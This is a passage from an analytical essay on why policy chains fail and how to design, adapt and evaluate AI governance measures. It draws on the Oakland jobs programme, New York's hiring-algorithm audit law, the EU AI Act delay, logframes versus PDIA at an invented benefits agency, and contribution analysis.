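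Researchers on gradual disempowerment are further from meeting Haas's definition of an epistemic community than the ozone chemists were. They broadly share values, but they still disagree about the main cause and have no agreed test for whether people have lost influence. In lending, the closest thing to such a test is to plant errors and measure how many are caught. Researchers and examiners could agree now on how many errors to plant, how obvious to make them and what catch rate should cause concern, so that the test is ready when a legislator asks for one.

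## Why long chains of action fail in execution

If a law required banks to plant errors and count how many their loan officers caught, officials would still have to write the detailed rules, banks would have to change how they work, and examiners would have to check that they had. Even if all of these people supported the law, it might achieve almost nothing.

That is roughly what happened to a jobs programme in Oakland, California. In 1966 the Economic Development Administration, a US federal agency, promised the city about $23 million in grants and loans, hoping to create some 3,000 jobs, mainly for unemployed people from minorities. One of the main projects was an aircraft hangar for a private company, which would expand and hire minority workers. The money was available, local leaders seemed to support the programme and there was little open conflict, according to *The EDA in Oakland*,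 a retrospective on the case. Three years later the agency had spent about $3 million, mostly on a road overpass and architects' fees, and had created very few jobs.

In *Implementation*, first published in 1973, Pressman and Wildavsky (1984) attributed the failure to problems "of a prosaic and everyday character", such as the need to maintain agreements after people had reached them, rather than to anyone's wrongdoing. They also counted 30 clearance points, at each of which the programme needed some actor's agreement. Because several parties had to consent at many of these points, the programme needed 70 separate agreements.

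### Multiplying the odds

If each agreement has probability *p*, and each is independent of the others, the chance of getting all *n* of them is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. Pressman and Wildavsky used this formula to show how quickly good odds turn into bad ones. Recalculated, their table looks like this:

| Chance of each agreement | Chance of getting all 70 | Number of agreements that takes the chance below half |
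|---|---|---|
| 80% | About 1 in 6 million | 4 |
| 90% | About 1 in 1,600 | 7 |
| 95% | 2.8% | 14 |
| 99% | 49% | 69 |

Reaching agreement takes time even when nobody refuses. If each of the 70 agreements took three weeks and none could start before the previous one finished, the programme would be four years late.

A plan for AI may need far fewer agreements and still be fragile. The bank supervisor's rule that loan officers must review a sample of rejected applications has about seven links:

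1. The supervisor proposes the rule.
2. It survives a public consultation.
3. Banks accept that their software falls under it.
4. They pass a sample of rejected applications to their officers.
5. The officers read them properly.
6. Examiners check that this is happening.
7. Banks correct the mistakes that officers find.

If each of the seven links has a 0.8 chance of holding, the chance that all seven hold is 0.8⁷, or about 0.21. A planner could reasonably judge that each link will probably hold and still have a plan that fails about four times out of five.

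### Asking again, and other replies

Governments build airports and pay pensions, which also require a great many agreements, so the table, taken literally, overstates how often such policies fail. In 1982 the political scientist Elinor Bowen replied that Pressman and Wildavsky had used only one part of probability theory. People who want a policy to succeed keep trying after a first refusal.

The simplest thing they can do is ask again. A link with a 0.8 chance of holding has a 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 chance of failing twice in a row, so one retry raises that chance of holding to 0.96. The chance that seven such links all hold is then 0.96⁷, or about 0.75, compared with 0.21 without retries. With up to three attempts at each agreement, even the chance of success in the 80% row of the Oakland table would rise from one in six million to 57%.

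They can also bundle approvals. If the supervisor could settle all seven matters in three packages, each with a 0.8 chance of passing, the chance that all three pass would be 0.51. A package may be harder to pass than any one item in it, because someone who dislikes one part can reject the whole. But three packages are still more likely to succeed than seven separate approvals as long as each package has a better than 0.59 chance.

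Early agreement can also make later agreement more likely. If the first two links each have a 0.8 chance of success, and their success raises the chance for each of the other five to 0.95, the chance that all seven succeed is about 0.50. The supervisor might therefore do better to start with the large bank that everyone watches, even if a small one would agree sooner. Bowen's last suggestion was to scale back the policy, for example by dropping the parts that need the most consent.

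A retry helps only if whatever blocked the first attempt might not block the second. If the supervisor rejected the rule because her minister opposes it, she will probably reject it again next month, and so will any colleague who answers to him. A planner who counted on retries would put the chance of success at 0.75 when it was much closer to 0.21.

Shared causes can also make a chain stronger than it looks. Suppose all seven links hold if the minister supports the rule and fail if he doesn't. If he has a 0.8 chance of supporting it, each link has a 0.8 chance of holding, and so does the whole chain. A chain can also be weaker than it looks when success at one link makes another less likely to hold. For example, if a strict rule survives consultation, the banks may fight harder over whether it covers them. If a planner knows only that each of the seven links has a 0.8 chance of holding,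 the chance that all seven hold could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8.

Multiplying the links' probabilities gives the right answer if each number is the probability that a link holds *given that all the earlier ones have held*. A planner should therefore ask whether officers would read the applications if their bank had fought the rule and lost. That is harder to answer than whether officers are generally conscientious, and the probability may be lower.

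A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same result. If a court case could lead banks to review rejections without the supervisor, the policy could succeed even if her chain failed. If two chains each have a 0.21 chance of working and don't fail for the same reasons, there is a 0.38 chance that at least one works.

Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, objected that the probabilities in the Oakland table had no empirical basis and that the model fits only one special kind of implementation. He thought success might require organisations that depend on one another, which a model of independent agreements leaves out. This seems right, so 0.21 is not reliable as a forecast. The arithmetic is more useful for comparing two designs of the same plan, since an error in the guessed odds will often affect both.

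### Where the links break

The formula treats all links alike, but AI rules tend to fail in a few recognisable ways. A planner can check for each one by asking a question.

| Break | Question |
|---|---|
| The duty is optional | What happens to someone who skips it? |
| The addressee lacks capacity | Who will do the work, and do they have the time and skill? |
| The subject of the rule decides whether it applies | Who can overrule a firm that says it is exempt? |
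| Front-line staff adapt the rule | What does following it cost the person at the desk? |
| The rule comes late | What can change before it takes effect? |

One law can break in several of these ways, as New York City found when it tried to regulate hiring software.

### New York's law on hiring algorithms

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses such software to screen applicants must hire an independent auditor every year to test it for race and sex bias, publish the results, and tell applicants that it uses the software. The law doesn't set a maximum for bias. The idea was that job seekers would read the audits and avoid employers with biased tools, so employers would buy fairer ones.

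*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested the early links of this chain. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a keen applicant might. After checking the results and asking employers for corrections, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit.

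Nobody can tell whether about 95% of employers broke the law, because the law covers software only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two firms could use identical software and only one would be covered, depending on how each described its hiring process. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

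Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders find no sign of compliance but can't establish a violation either. A missing audit might mean that the employer doesn't use such software, has never heard of the law, or paid for an audit and hid the result. The study is limited because its sample leaned towards firms that hire Cornell University graduates, and because the students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice an employer sent afterwards.

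The published audits were suspiciously good. American regulators often divide the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most, and look more closely if the result is below 0.8. Only nine of 386 published ratios were below that threshold. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then not published it.

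Employers had a good reason not to publish audits. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year, and the city acted only on complaints, so the expected penalty was tiny. A published audit showing bias could help an applicant win a far more expensive discrimination case. A cautious lawyer could therefore advise a client that skipping the required audit was safer.

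State auditors then examined the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency responsible for enforcing the hiring law. In a December 2025 report, they called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The state auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems. Enforcement depends on complaints, but when the auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

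The department agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations, and the city has since given it more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new research and analytics division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, whose early priorities include algorithmic decisions. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing city laws. In late November, Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) still listed New York among the cities and states that protect workers from biased hiring software.

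Adding staff should improve reviews, but it won't by itself settle which employers the law covers. The department also agreed to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their software where appropriate, which could help more. An inspector who sits beside a recruiter can see how much weight the score gets, even if the company's lawyer has described it differently.

### What happens at the front desk

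The city had a written procedure for judging whether an employer had broken the law, including an enforcement workbook and a technology office to consult. The state auditors found that the department's reviewers had used neither.

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky studied teachers, police officers and welfare workers, who have too many cases, too little time and a good deal of freedom in how they handle each one. They cope by inventing routines and shortcuts. Lipsky argued that these routines effectively become the policy, whatever the legislature wrote. This can happen even when staff aren't lazy or hostile, because a welfare worker with 200 clients can't follow a manual that assumes she has 40.

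A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score from a statistical algorithm when deciding whether to release someone before trial. Its supporters expected it to keep many low-risk people out of jail. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly. Even these changes faded as judges returned to their old habits.

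Kentucky's judges gave the software less influence than legislators had intended, while hurried loan officers might give theirs more by approving whatever it recommends. Both choices make sense for the people making them, because a judge who releases someone dangerous may face news coverage, and an officer who disagrees with the software has to explain the delay. Anyone writing a rule for either group should first find out what happens to staff who follow it and turn out to be wrong.

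### What OpenAI's framework requires

Some duties fail because nobody is required to carry them out. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its plan for testing its models for dangerous capabilities and deciding on safeguards. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined whether each passage of the April 2025 version demands, requests, encourages or merely allows an action. For example, a car requests that the driver wear a seat belt if it beeps until the belt is fastened, and demands it if it won't start otherwise. They found many requests in the framework but no demands.

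The framework gives priority to testing for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Coggins and colleagues compared it with a list of 24 AI risk categories and found that it calls for systematic testing in only three. The company may still test for the others, which include loss of human agency and concentration of power.

Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the chief executive appoints its members, can reject its advice and can decide without it. The board can reverse his decisions. OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model, but it must say so publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

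Parts of the analysis are too harsh. Coggins and colleagues stress that the framework is only a PDF, but so are most company policies, and employees often follow them. They also say that the chief executive co-leads the board's safety committee, but OpenAI had already reconstituted the committee without him in September 2024. Their main point still holds. Even if a researcher persuaded OpenAI to add a test to the framework, a later chief executive could ignore it.

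California's 2025 AI safety law, in force since January 2026, now requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and comply with them, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This makes some of the promises in them enforceable. But if a framework lets the chief executive overrule his safety advisers, he can do so without violating it.

The 2025 findings may also no longer apply to the framework's current wording, because Axios reported in August 2026 that a revision was coming (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). In September, OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra its first model to cross the framework's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, and limited access to its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. People sometimes carry out optional duties, even burdensome ones, but an outsider planning several years ahead can't rely on that, because the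 company that makes the promise also decides when it applies.

### Europe's late start

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets binding duties for "high-risk" systems, including software that judges whether a person is creditworthy. For example, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027. It postponed the duties for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices to 2 August 2028, as National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

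There was a reasonable case for waiting, because the technical standards for compliance were late and some governments had not yet chosen authorities to enforce the rules. If the duties had begun anyway, companies might have produced a lot of paperwork that no one was ready to check, as New York's employers did on a smaller scale. A delay can fix a lack of capacity if officials use the time to finish the standards and train inspectors.

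A sixteen-month delay also gives organizations time to hand more decisions to AI. By the end of 2027, a bank may no longer have the experienced officers it needs to meet a duty of human oversight. The original Act also largely exempted private users' high-risk systems that were already on the market when the duties began, unless their design later changed significantly. If the cutoff for that exemption moves with the deadline, more systems will be exempt.

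Opponents can use the extra time too. Colorado had already postponed its AI Act when the governor signed the weaker replacement. Europe may not do the same, but a planner should treat a distant start date as another link that can fail. She could ask for part of the duty to begin early. For instance, banks could start counting overrides a year before they had to change anything. This would cost banks little and leave a record of what was lost in the meantime.

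### Designing a chain that can survive

Pressman and Wildavsky thought that the Oakland programme relied on more steps than it needed. The agency paid for buildings in the hope that companies would use them, expand and hire minority workers. It could instead have paid part of these workers' wages after an employer had hired them. That would have removed the architects, the port and the hangar from the chain, and the government would have paid only for jobs that existed.

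Illinois similarly shortened the chain for hiring software. Since January 2026, using AI in employment decisions there has been a civil rights violation if the effect is to discriminate, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). New York's approach depended on a job seeker finding a table of ratios, understanding it and applying elsewhere. The Illinois law requires none of these steps, and its broad definition of AI makes it harder for employers to declare themselves exempt. The shorter chain is still far from reliable, because an applicant may never learn that software rejected her unfairly.

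Shortening a chain means removing an agreement or action that could fail, not just merging two boxes on a diagram. The bank supervisor could write her rule to cover any software that rejects an applicant before a person has read the application, which would leave banks much less to argue about at the third link. She could also require the software supplier to select the sample, so that no bank manager has to remember to do it.

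Some clearance points are worth keeping. A public consultation lets banks point out that a rule would delay emergency loans, and a court that can strike down the rule protects people from a careless supervisor. Added clearance points also make automation less likely to go ahead. A firm that needs its staff council's agreement before it replaces loan officers with software has one more step that can fail, and someone worried about competitive delegation may welcome that.

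If a link in the chain can't be removed, a second route around it may help. Besides the supervisor's sample, a borrower could have the right to ask for a person to review her rejected application. Unlike the sample, this route doesn't depend on examiners having enough time, but it does depend on her knowing that she can ask. If both routes apply only when the bank admits that software made the decision, the bank can block both by denying it, and the second route adds little.

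Backup helps most at the weakest link in a chain. If three links have independent chances of success of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the whole chain has a 0.24 chance. Raising one of the strong links to 0.99 increases that to only 0.27, while adding a second, independent route around the weak link, also with a 0.3 chance, increases it to 0.41. People often work on the strong links instead because they know how to improve them, as when a research group keeps improving its report.

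It is also usually best to test the weak link first. Suppose pilots of the weak link and a strong one cost £20,000 each, and the group will abandon the plan if either fails. Starting with the weak link costs £26,000 on average, while starting with the strong one costs £38,000. But if testing the weak link cost £200,000, it would be slightly cheaper to run the other pilot first. In general, the best test to start with is the one with the highest chance of failure per pound.

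A meeting may be the simplest useful test of the lending rule. The supervisor could show her draft definition to lawyers from ten banks and ask each whether it would cover the bank's current software. If eight said no, she could rewrite the definition that week. She would learn of the problem much sooner than in New York, where the law had been in place for two years before anyone published a count of the missing audits.

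## Fixed plans and step-by-step adaptation

A bank supervisor can rewrite a draft rule in the week after she shows it to ten banks' lawyers. She has much less freedom once a ministry has approved a plan stating what she will do, by when and at what cost. The plan lets the ministry hold her to her promises, but it also commits her to acting on what she believed before she had tried anything.

Aid agencies have argued about this trade-off for decades, and two of their methods are near its extremes. A logframe is a planning table that fixes a project's goal, purpose, outputs, activities, indicators and assumptions in advance. In problem-driven iterative adaptation (PDIA), teams start from a problem that local people recognise, then try small steps and review them often instead of following a fixed plan.

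### A logframe for a benefits agency

The consultant Leon Rosenberg and his colleagues prepared the first logframe in 1969 and 1970 for USAID, the American aid agency. *Logical Frameworks* (Gasper, 2000) reports that thirty years later nearly every aid funder used one, usually as a requirement. The original had four rows and four columns, with inputs such as money and staff in the bottom row. Many later versions list activities there instead.

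In this invented example, an agency decides claims for disability benefit. Software recommends a decision on each claim, and a caseworker accepts or rejects it. Two years ago caseworkers opened the claimant's file in 85% of cases, but now they open it in 40%. Nobody told them to read fewer files, but they had a daily quota, software that is usually right, and a button that accepts a recommendation with one click, and these led to the change.

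| Objective | Indicator | Source of data | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: fewer people wrongly lose benefits | Wrongful refusals fall from 12% of refusals to 6% | Yearly re-examination of 500 refusals | |
| Purpose: caseworkers read claims before deciding | They open 90% of files by month 18 | Software log | Caseworkers who read a file spot the software's mistakes |
| Output: caseworkers who know how to question the software | 400 complete a course by month 6 | Attendance records | Managers give them time to read |
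| Activity: write and run the course | Trainers start by month 2 | Payroll | Offices release staff to attend |

A reader starts at the bottom and moves up through the last column. If the agency runs the course and offices release their staff, 400 caseworkers will complete it. If they complete it and have time to read, they will open the files. If they open the files and can spot mistakes, fewer people will wrongly lose benefits. One false assumption is enough to stop the plan, even if the agency does everything it promised.

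Writing the plan as a logframe has advantages. British aid officials gave the example of a project whose stated objective was to send three fisheries experts to a country to promote fishery development. That objective confuses what the project supplies with what it should improve, so the project could seem successful as soon as the experts arrived. A logframe separates the two into different rows. It also gives a minister one page in the same format for every project, and she can check in month 6 whether 400 people took the course. In the 1990s, social planners at the British aid ministry used the assumptions column to raise questions that engineers and economists had previously been able to dismiss.

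### How the table goes wrong

Gasper's criticisms mostly concern what people do with the table once money depends on it. In one habit, which he calls "lock-frame", staff fill in the boxes and never update them. Suppose the benefits agency learns in month 4 that caseworkers skip files because of the quota, and that the course makes no difference. The target in the approved plan is still 400 people by month 6, so it is easiest for the project's manager to keep running the course.

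People also squeeze too many steps into four rows, which USAID staff called "jamming". A manpower-planning project in Jamaica used lower national unemployment as the indicator for its goal, although many forces stronger than the project affected that figure. A plan that led from a one-day course to "citizens keep their influence over the state" would have the same fault.

Planners tend to fill in the assumptions last, when they are tired after hours spent on indicators. The indicators can then distort the work. Gasper mentions police forces that found it easier to invent crimes and solve them on paper than to investigate real ones. A caseworker can open a file, close it three seconds later and count towards the 90%. Someone who looks only at the chosen indicators may also miss unintended effects, such as claimants waiting longer for a decision.

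Germany's technical aid agency, GTZ, made the largest attempt to fix these problems. From the 1980s it built the logframe table into workshops where the people involved were supposed to analyse the problem together. Many workshops became rituals without broad participation, and staff treated the resulting tables as rules they couldn't change. In 1996 and 1997 GTZ relaunched the logframe as one tool among many.

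This evidence, from interviews and aid agencies' reviews of their own experience, shows how logframes fail, but not that projects with them do worse than similar projects without them. Gasper thinks the logframe works as a quick sketch but goes wrong as a binding contract. He warned earlier, in *Evaluating the "Logical Framework Approach"* (1999), that evaluators who automatically put auditing first may learn less from a project.

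### Copying the form of a reform

Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2012), in *Escaping Capability Traps through Problem-Driven Iterative Adaptation (PDIA)*, object to fixed plans for a different reason. They describe an African country whose government was about to start its sixth large education project. The previous five, over twenty years, had all promised new schools and a more capable ministry but delivered only the schools.

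They blame much of this on isomorphic mimicry, in which an institution copies the form of a reform without its function. For instance, donors reward governments for passing laws that require competitive bidding. A government can pass the law, collect the money and keep buying from the same supplier. The benefits agency could do something similar by appointing a chief AI officer and adding a box that caseworkers tick to confirm they have read the file. A ministry that counted ticks would record full compliance even if caseworkers had not read the files.

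PDIA has four principles:

1. People in the institution start from a problem in its performance that they recognise themselves, rather than from a solution that worked elsewhere.
2. Someone with power gives them permission to experiment, including permission to depart from the usual rules.
3. They try small steps, review the results quickly and use what they learn in the next step.
4. They involve many people, especially the front-line staff who will have to carry out the change.

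A team can break a problem down by drawing a fishbone diagram, which puts the problem at the head and its causes along the bones. Andrews and colleagues give the example of a country whose textbooks cost 30% more than its neighbours' and arrive a month late. The causes include slow ministries, a supplier who ignores complaints, and a contract that goes to the same firm every year. A reformer who started from "best practice" would probably demand competitive bidding, which addresses only part of the problem. The team might instead spend a month recording deliveries in a few districts, changing its method as it learned which people gave reliable answers. It might keep the single supplier but sign the contract earlier and have local communities check the deliveries.

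*Building State Capability* (2017), a later book by the same three researchers, adds a check for choosing where to begin. For each cause, the team asks whether it has authority (someone with power supports the step), acceptance (the people affected will go along with it) and ability (the staff, money and skills exist). If one is missing, the first step may be to build it.

### Three cycles at the agency

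The invented agency's fishbone might have four bones:

| Cause of unread claims | Authority | Acceptance | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each caseworker must decide 30 claims a day | Yes, the regional director can change this in one office | Yes, for a month | Yes |
| Staff see the recommendation before the evidence | Yes, for a trial | Staff are unsure | The supplier needs four weeks |
| Newer staff have never judged a claim without software | Yes | Unknown | A few experienced staff could teach them |
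| Rejecting a recommendation requires a written explanation | No, this needs the ministry's lawyers | Yes | Yes |

The team starts with the quota in one office of ten caseworkers. Before changing anything, it slips 50 made-up claims with wrong recommendations into their work, and they catch 10. It then lowers the quota from 30 claims to 24 for four weeks. Caseworkers open 75% of files, up from 40%, but catch only 12 of the next 50 errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They say they read files with the recommendation on the screen and look for reasons to agree with it. By then, 1,200 claims have piled up.

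The supplier has now finished its work, so in the second cycle the software hides its recommendation on one claim in five until the caseworker has recorded a view. The daily quota returns to 30, but each of these claims counts as two, so a caseworker decides 25 claims a day. The team plants its errors among the claims with hidden recommendations, and caseworkers catch 31 of 50. Experienced staff catch 26 of 30, but those who have always worked with the software catch only 5 of 20.

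In the third cycle, the newer staff spend two hours a week with an experienced colleague, deciding old claims without the software. Eight weeks later they catch 11 of 20. The backlog has reached at least 4,200 claims, about 14 days' work for the office, and the regional director has to decide whether to hire more people or stop.

The logframe's indicator for reading would have made the first cycle look like a success. A better indicator could have avoided that, but few planners would have known at the start that experience was the main difference between staff who caught errors and staff who didn't. In each cycle, the team also used the result to change the failed step rather than just retry it. But it changed several things in one small office, so it can't be sure which of them helped.

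### When local judgement does better

The best evidence on this choice concerns how tightly aid agencies control their staff. In *Navigation by Judgment* (2018), the political scientist Dan Honig analysed ratings of more than 14,000 projects from nine aid agencies, along with eight case studies. He compared agencies that used measurable targets to steer projects from headquarters with those that left more to the judgement of field staff. Leaving more to field staff helped particularly where conditions were unpredictable and results were hard to measure. Targets made more sense for work such as building a road, where a distant manager can check the results.

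Honig's comparison wasn't an experiment, so agencies that trust their staff may also differ in other ways. The ratings mostly came from the agencies themselves. An older study of about 6,000 World Bank projects, which Andrews and colleagues cite, had a broadly similar result. The quality of the individual manager was significantly related to how well a project turned out.

Neither study tests PDIA. The 2012 paper was a proposal, and its textbook example was hypothetical. Since then, PDIA's supporters have published accounts from several countries, mainly case studies and often by people who helped run the work. These can't show what the same officials would have achieved with an ordinary plan. PDIA also depends on a superior who tolerates failed attempts. The Accountability Initiative, an Indian research group, argues that PDIA would need structural changes in India, including a larger role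 for junior officials and different incentives for trial and error.

Honig's findings suggest that the benefits agency should rely on local judgement, because careful reading is hard to measure and the software keeps changing. But the agency's problem is that its staff are using their judgement less and less, so a method that relies on front-line judgement may be least effective in the offices that most need it.

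### Complexity and AI governance

Several writers argue that AI governance as a whole should become more adaptive because AI and society form a complex system, whose behaviour is hard to infer from its parts. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) recommends intervening early, revising rules as information arrives, and acting on incomplete evidence when a harm could spread fast.

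The argument for acting early depends on harm growing faster than the burden of preventing it. If a harm doubles every month, waiting six months makes it 64 times as large, while six months of a precaution is only six times the burden of one month. This is why closing a border can be worthwhile early in a pandemic and almost useless later. The argument applies better to a fault that spreads from one AI system to another than to the benefits agency, where reading declined over two years. The better reason for the agency to act early is that its experienced staff are leaving.

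Kolt and colleagues support their description of AI with research on feedback loops and on abilities that appear unexpectedly as models grow. They take their governance advice from pandemics and climate policy, and don't test it on AI rules. Some of this advice could make disempowerment worse. They suggest that human oversight may be too slow to work at scale and automated oversight may become necessary. At the agency, a second AI could catch the first one's mistakes while caseworkers read even less.

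Two December 2025 papers by Hugo Roger Paz of Argentina's National University of Tucumán go further. One, the white paper *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025), describes a hypothetical regulator that imposes strict duties on high-risk AI. Firms respond by splitting each decision among several smaller systems that all fall below the high-risk threshold. The firms pass every audit, human oversight becomes nominal, and discrimination continues. Paz says this pattern recurs in practice but gives no examples. New York's hiring law is better evidence, since most employers who responded to researchers said the law didn't cover them.

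The other paper, *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025), does have data, but about engineering students. At Paz's university, the longest chain of prerequisites was fourteen courses long, so one early failure could delay a student for years. In simulations, raising pass rates or relaxing the rules helped only modestly unless the university also shortened these chains. Some combinations of reforms kept struggling students enrolled longer without reducing dropout.

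This suggests that a reform can fail because of the conditions around it, as the agency's course might fail because of the quota. But the evidence comes from one university and partly from a simulation, and applying it to AI companies rather than students is still an analogy. Paz acknowledges that nobody has implemented the proposed framework for AI, and that mistakes in education are often easier to reverse than mistakes in AI. The three papers give regulators good reasons to ask how firms will adapt to a rule, but they don't show that adaptive AI regulation works better than ordinary regulation.

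### When there is less and less to learn from

Adapting step by step requires feedback and reversible steps. If gradual disempowerment happens as Kulveit and colleagues describe, feedback would get worse and steps would become harder to reverse. The agency now learns about mistakes from planted errors, which experienced staff have to design, and from claimants who appeal. If the appeal tribunal adopted the same software, it might make the same mistakes and uphold wrong decisions. Once the experienced caseworkers had left, the agency couldn't easily go back to deciding claims without the software.

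How serious this objection is depends on how fast the team learns compared with how fast it loses skills. If a fifth of experienced staff leave each year and nobody replaces their skills, about half remain after three years (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). In that time, a team that reviews its work every month has 36 chances to notice and respond, while a legislature that revisits a law every three years has one. The objection is therefore much stronger against adapting national policy than against adapting one office's routine.

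Another weakness of PDIA here is that people may choose the wrong problem. Caseworkers and managers face the backlog every day but may never meet a claimant whom the software wrongly refuses. If asked to name their problem, they might well say "too many claims", and their first small step might be to let the software decide the easy ones. That step would probably work, and so would the next. Each would be reviewed as a success, and by adapting in this way the agency would end up removing people from the decision.

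Andrews and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty. They cite research on Burkina Faso, where health reformers paid little attention to unequal access, partly because they had no widely shared measure of it. Planted errors could serve as such a measure at the agency. Adding claimants to the team would also help, but they would need enough influence to outweigh managers who want the backlog gone.

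### Fixed limits and adaptable means

The agency could combine the two methods by having the ministry fix a few limits and letting each office work out how to stay within them. The limits might be:

- Caseworkers decide a random 5% of claims before they see the software's recommendation.
- If an office catches fewer than half its planted errors for two months in a row, the software's refusals there stop taking effect until a second caseworker has examined them.
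- The agency keeps enough trained staff to handle urgent claims for two weeks without the software.

Everything else, such as quotas, training and screen layout, would stay open to experiment. The limits could go in a short logframe, so the ministry could compare offices and hold each to account. The team would review the assumptions every three months and could replace the course without getting a new plan approved.

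Fixed limits protect against slow decline, because a team that compares each month only with the last may accept every small drop. Suppose an office catches 62% of errors at first, and that share falls by one percentage point a month. No single monthly drop would look alarming, but the share would fall below half in the thirteenth month and trigger the second limit in the fourteenth.

Such limits cost money. In an office that decides 300 claims a day, 5% is 15 claims. If each takes an extra half-hour, the office loses seven and a half hours a day, roughly the work of one caseworker in ten. The ministry might also choose the wrong numbers. It could reduce that risk by testing them in a few offices first and setting a date to review them.

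The people under pressure to clear the backlog shouldn't be able to change the limits. Kolt and colleagues list the 2023 US executive order on AI among frameworks that governments can adapt, since a president could modify or revoke it. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Putting the agency's limits in a law would make them harder to remove, though legislators also give in to pressure, as they did when they postponed Europe's AI duties.

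The limits would be hardest to defend if the software became clearly better than the caseworkers. The agency could still protect claimants by having a caseworker decide each claim first, the software check the decision, and a second caseworker settle any disagreement. The ministry would then pay about a tenth of the office's wages mainly to keep people able to judge claims, and it would have to explain that cost to claimants waiting in the backlog.

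## Testing whether an intervention contributed

Suppose the benefits agency hides the software's recommendation on some claims, and a year later its caseworkers catch more planted errors. To find out whether hiding the recommendation helped, the agency could make the change in only half its offices, chosen at random, and use the rest as a control group. The control group's results would show roughly what would have happened without the change.

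Evaluators can rarely make such a comparison for measures against structural risks. Hjort and colleagues could test their session on tax letters because Brazil has thousands of mayors, but it has only one national economy. If a government taxes AI revenue, nobody can observe the same country in the same year without the tax. If wages rise afterwards, the cause might be the end of a recession. A neighbouring country without the tax is a poor control group, since it differs in many other ways and companies can move there to avoid paying. The harm may also be decades away, so an evaluator who has to report next year can't measure it.

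The usual alternative is theory-based evaluation. Evaluators check each link in an intervention's theory of change, asking whether the step happened, why, and what else could explain it. They usually try to support a contribution claim, meaning that the intervention was one of the causes of an observed change.

### Mayne's six steps

The Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed the best-known version, contribution analysis, around 2000. He wrote for public managers who could show that results had improved, but not that their programme had contributed.

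Imagine that a research group publishes a study in January showing that lending software turns down good applicants. In April a newspaper exposes a lender with faulty software. In June the bank supervisor orders loan officers to review a sample of rejected applications, and the group would like to know whether it can claim some credit. Mayne's six steps would go like this:

1. Set out the question about cause and effect. The group asks whether its study was one of the reasons for the rule, since it clearly wasn't the only one.
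2. Write down the theory of change, its assumptions and the rival explanations. In this theory, the supervisor's staff read the study, took the harm seriously and persuaded her to act. The main rival explanation is that the newspaper story would have been enough.
3. Gather the evidence that already exists, such as drafts of the rule, minutes of meetings and the group's own monitoring journal.
4. Write the contribution story and look for its weak points. The group may find that it met the supervisor's staff twice, but that nothing shows any of them read the study.
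5. Collect more evidence on the weak points. An evaluator could interview the official who drafted the rule, and ask the banks' lobbyists what they think changed the supervisor's mind.
6. Revise the story. If the official had never heard of the study, the group should probably drop its claim. If the evidence is still mixed, it can look for weak points again.

Mayne thought a reasonable person could accept a contribution claim if the theory made sense, the group had done what it planned, the expected steps had taken place, and the evaluator had examined the other influences. This is much weaker than the proof a good experiment can give.

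### One cause in a package

The study may have contributed even though it could never have produced the rule by itself. The philosopher J. L. Mackie analysed causes of this kind in 1965, using the example of a short circuit that burns down a house. The short circuit isn't enough by itself, because there must also be something flammable nearby and no sprinkler. Together these conditions are sufficient, and the others wouldn't have started a fire without the short circuit. But the house could also have burned down another way, for instance if someone had knocked over an oil stove.

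In the lending example, the package might consist of the study, the newspaper story and a rule revision the supervisor had already scheduled. The study showed officials how many good applicants were losing out, the newspaper story made the minister care, and the revision gave the supervisor an occasion to act. If the three together were sufficient to produce the new rule, and the story and the revision wouldn't have been sufficient without the study, then the study contributed, even if a court ruling could have produced the same rule without it.

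Funders sometimes ask what share of a result belongs to them. If the rule needed all three parts of the package, there is no good way to divide the credit, because removing any one part would have prevented the rule. Attributing 30% of the rule to the study would be like attributing 30% of the fire to the short circuit.

### How much a piece of evidence should count

Process tracing is a way of judging evidence about how something happened in a single case. Political scientists developed it for questions such as why a particular war began. Its basic idea is that evidence supports a claim only when people would be less likely to find that evidence if the claim were false.

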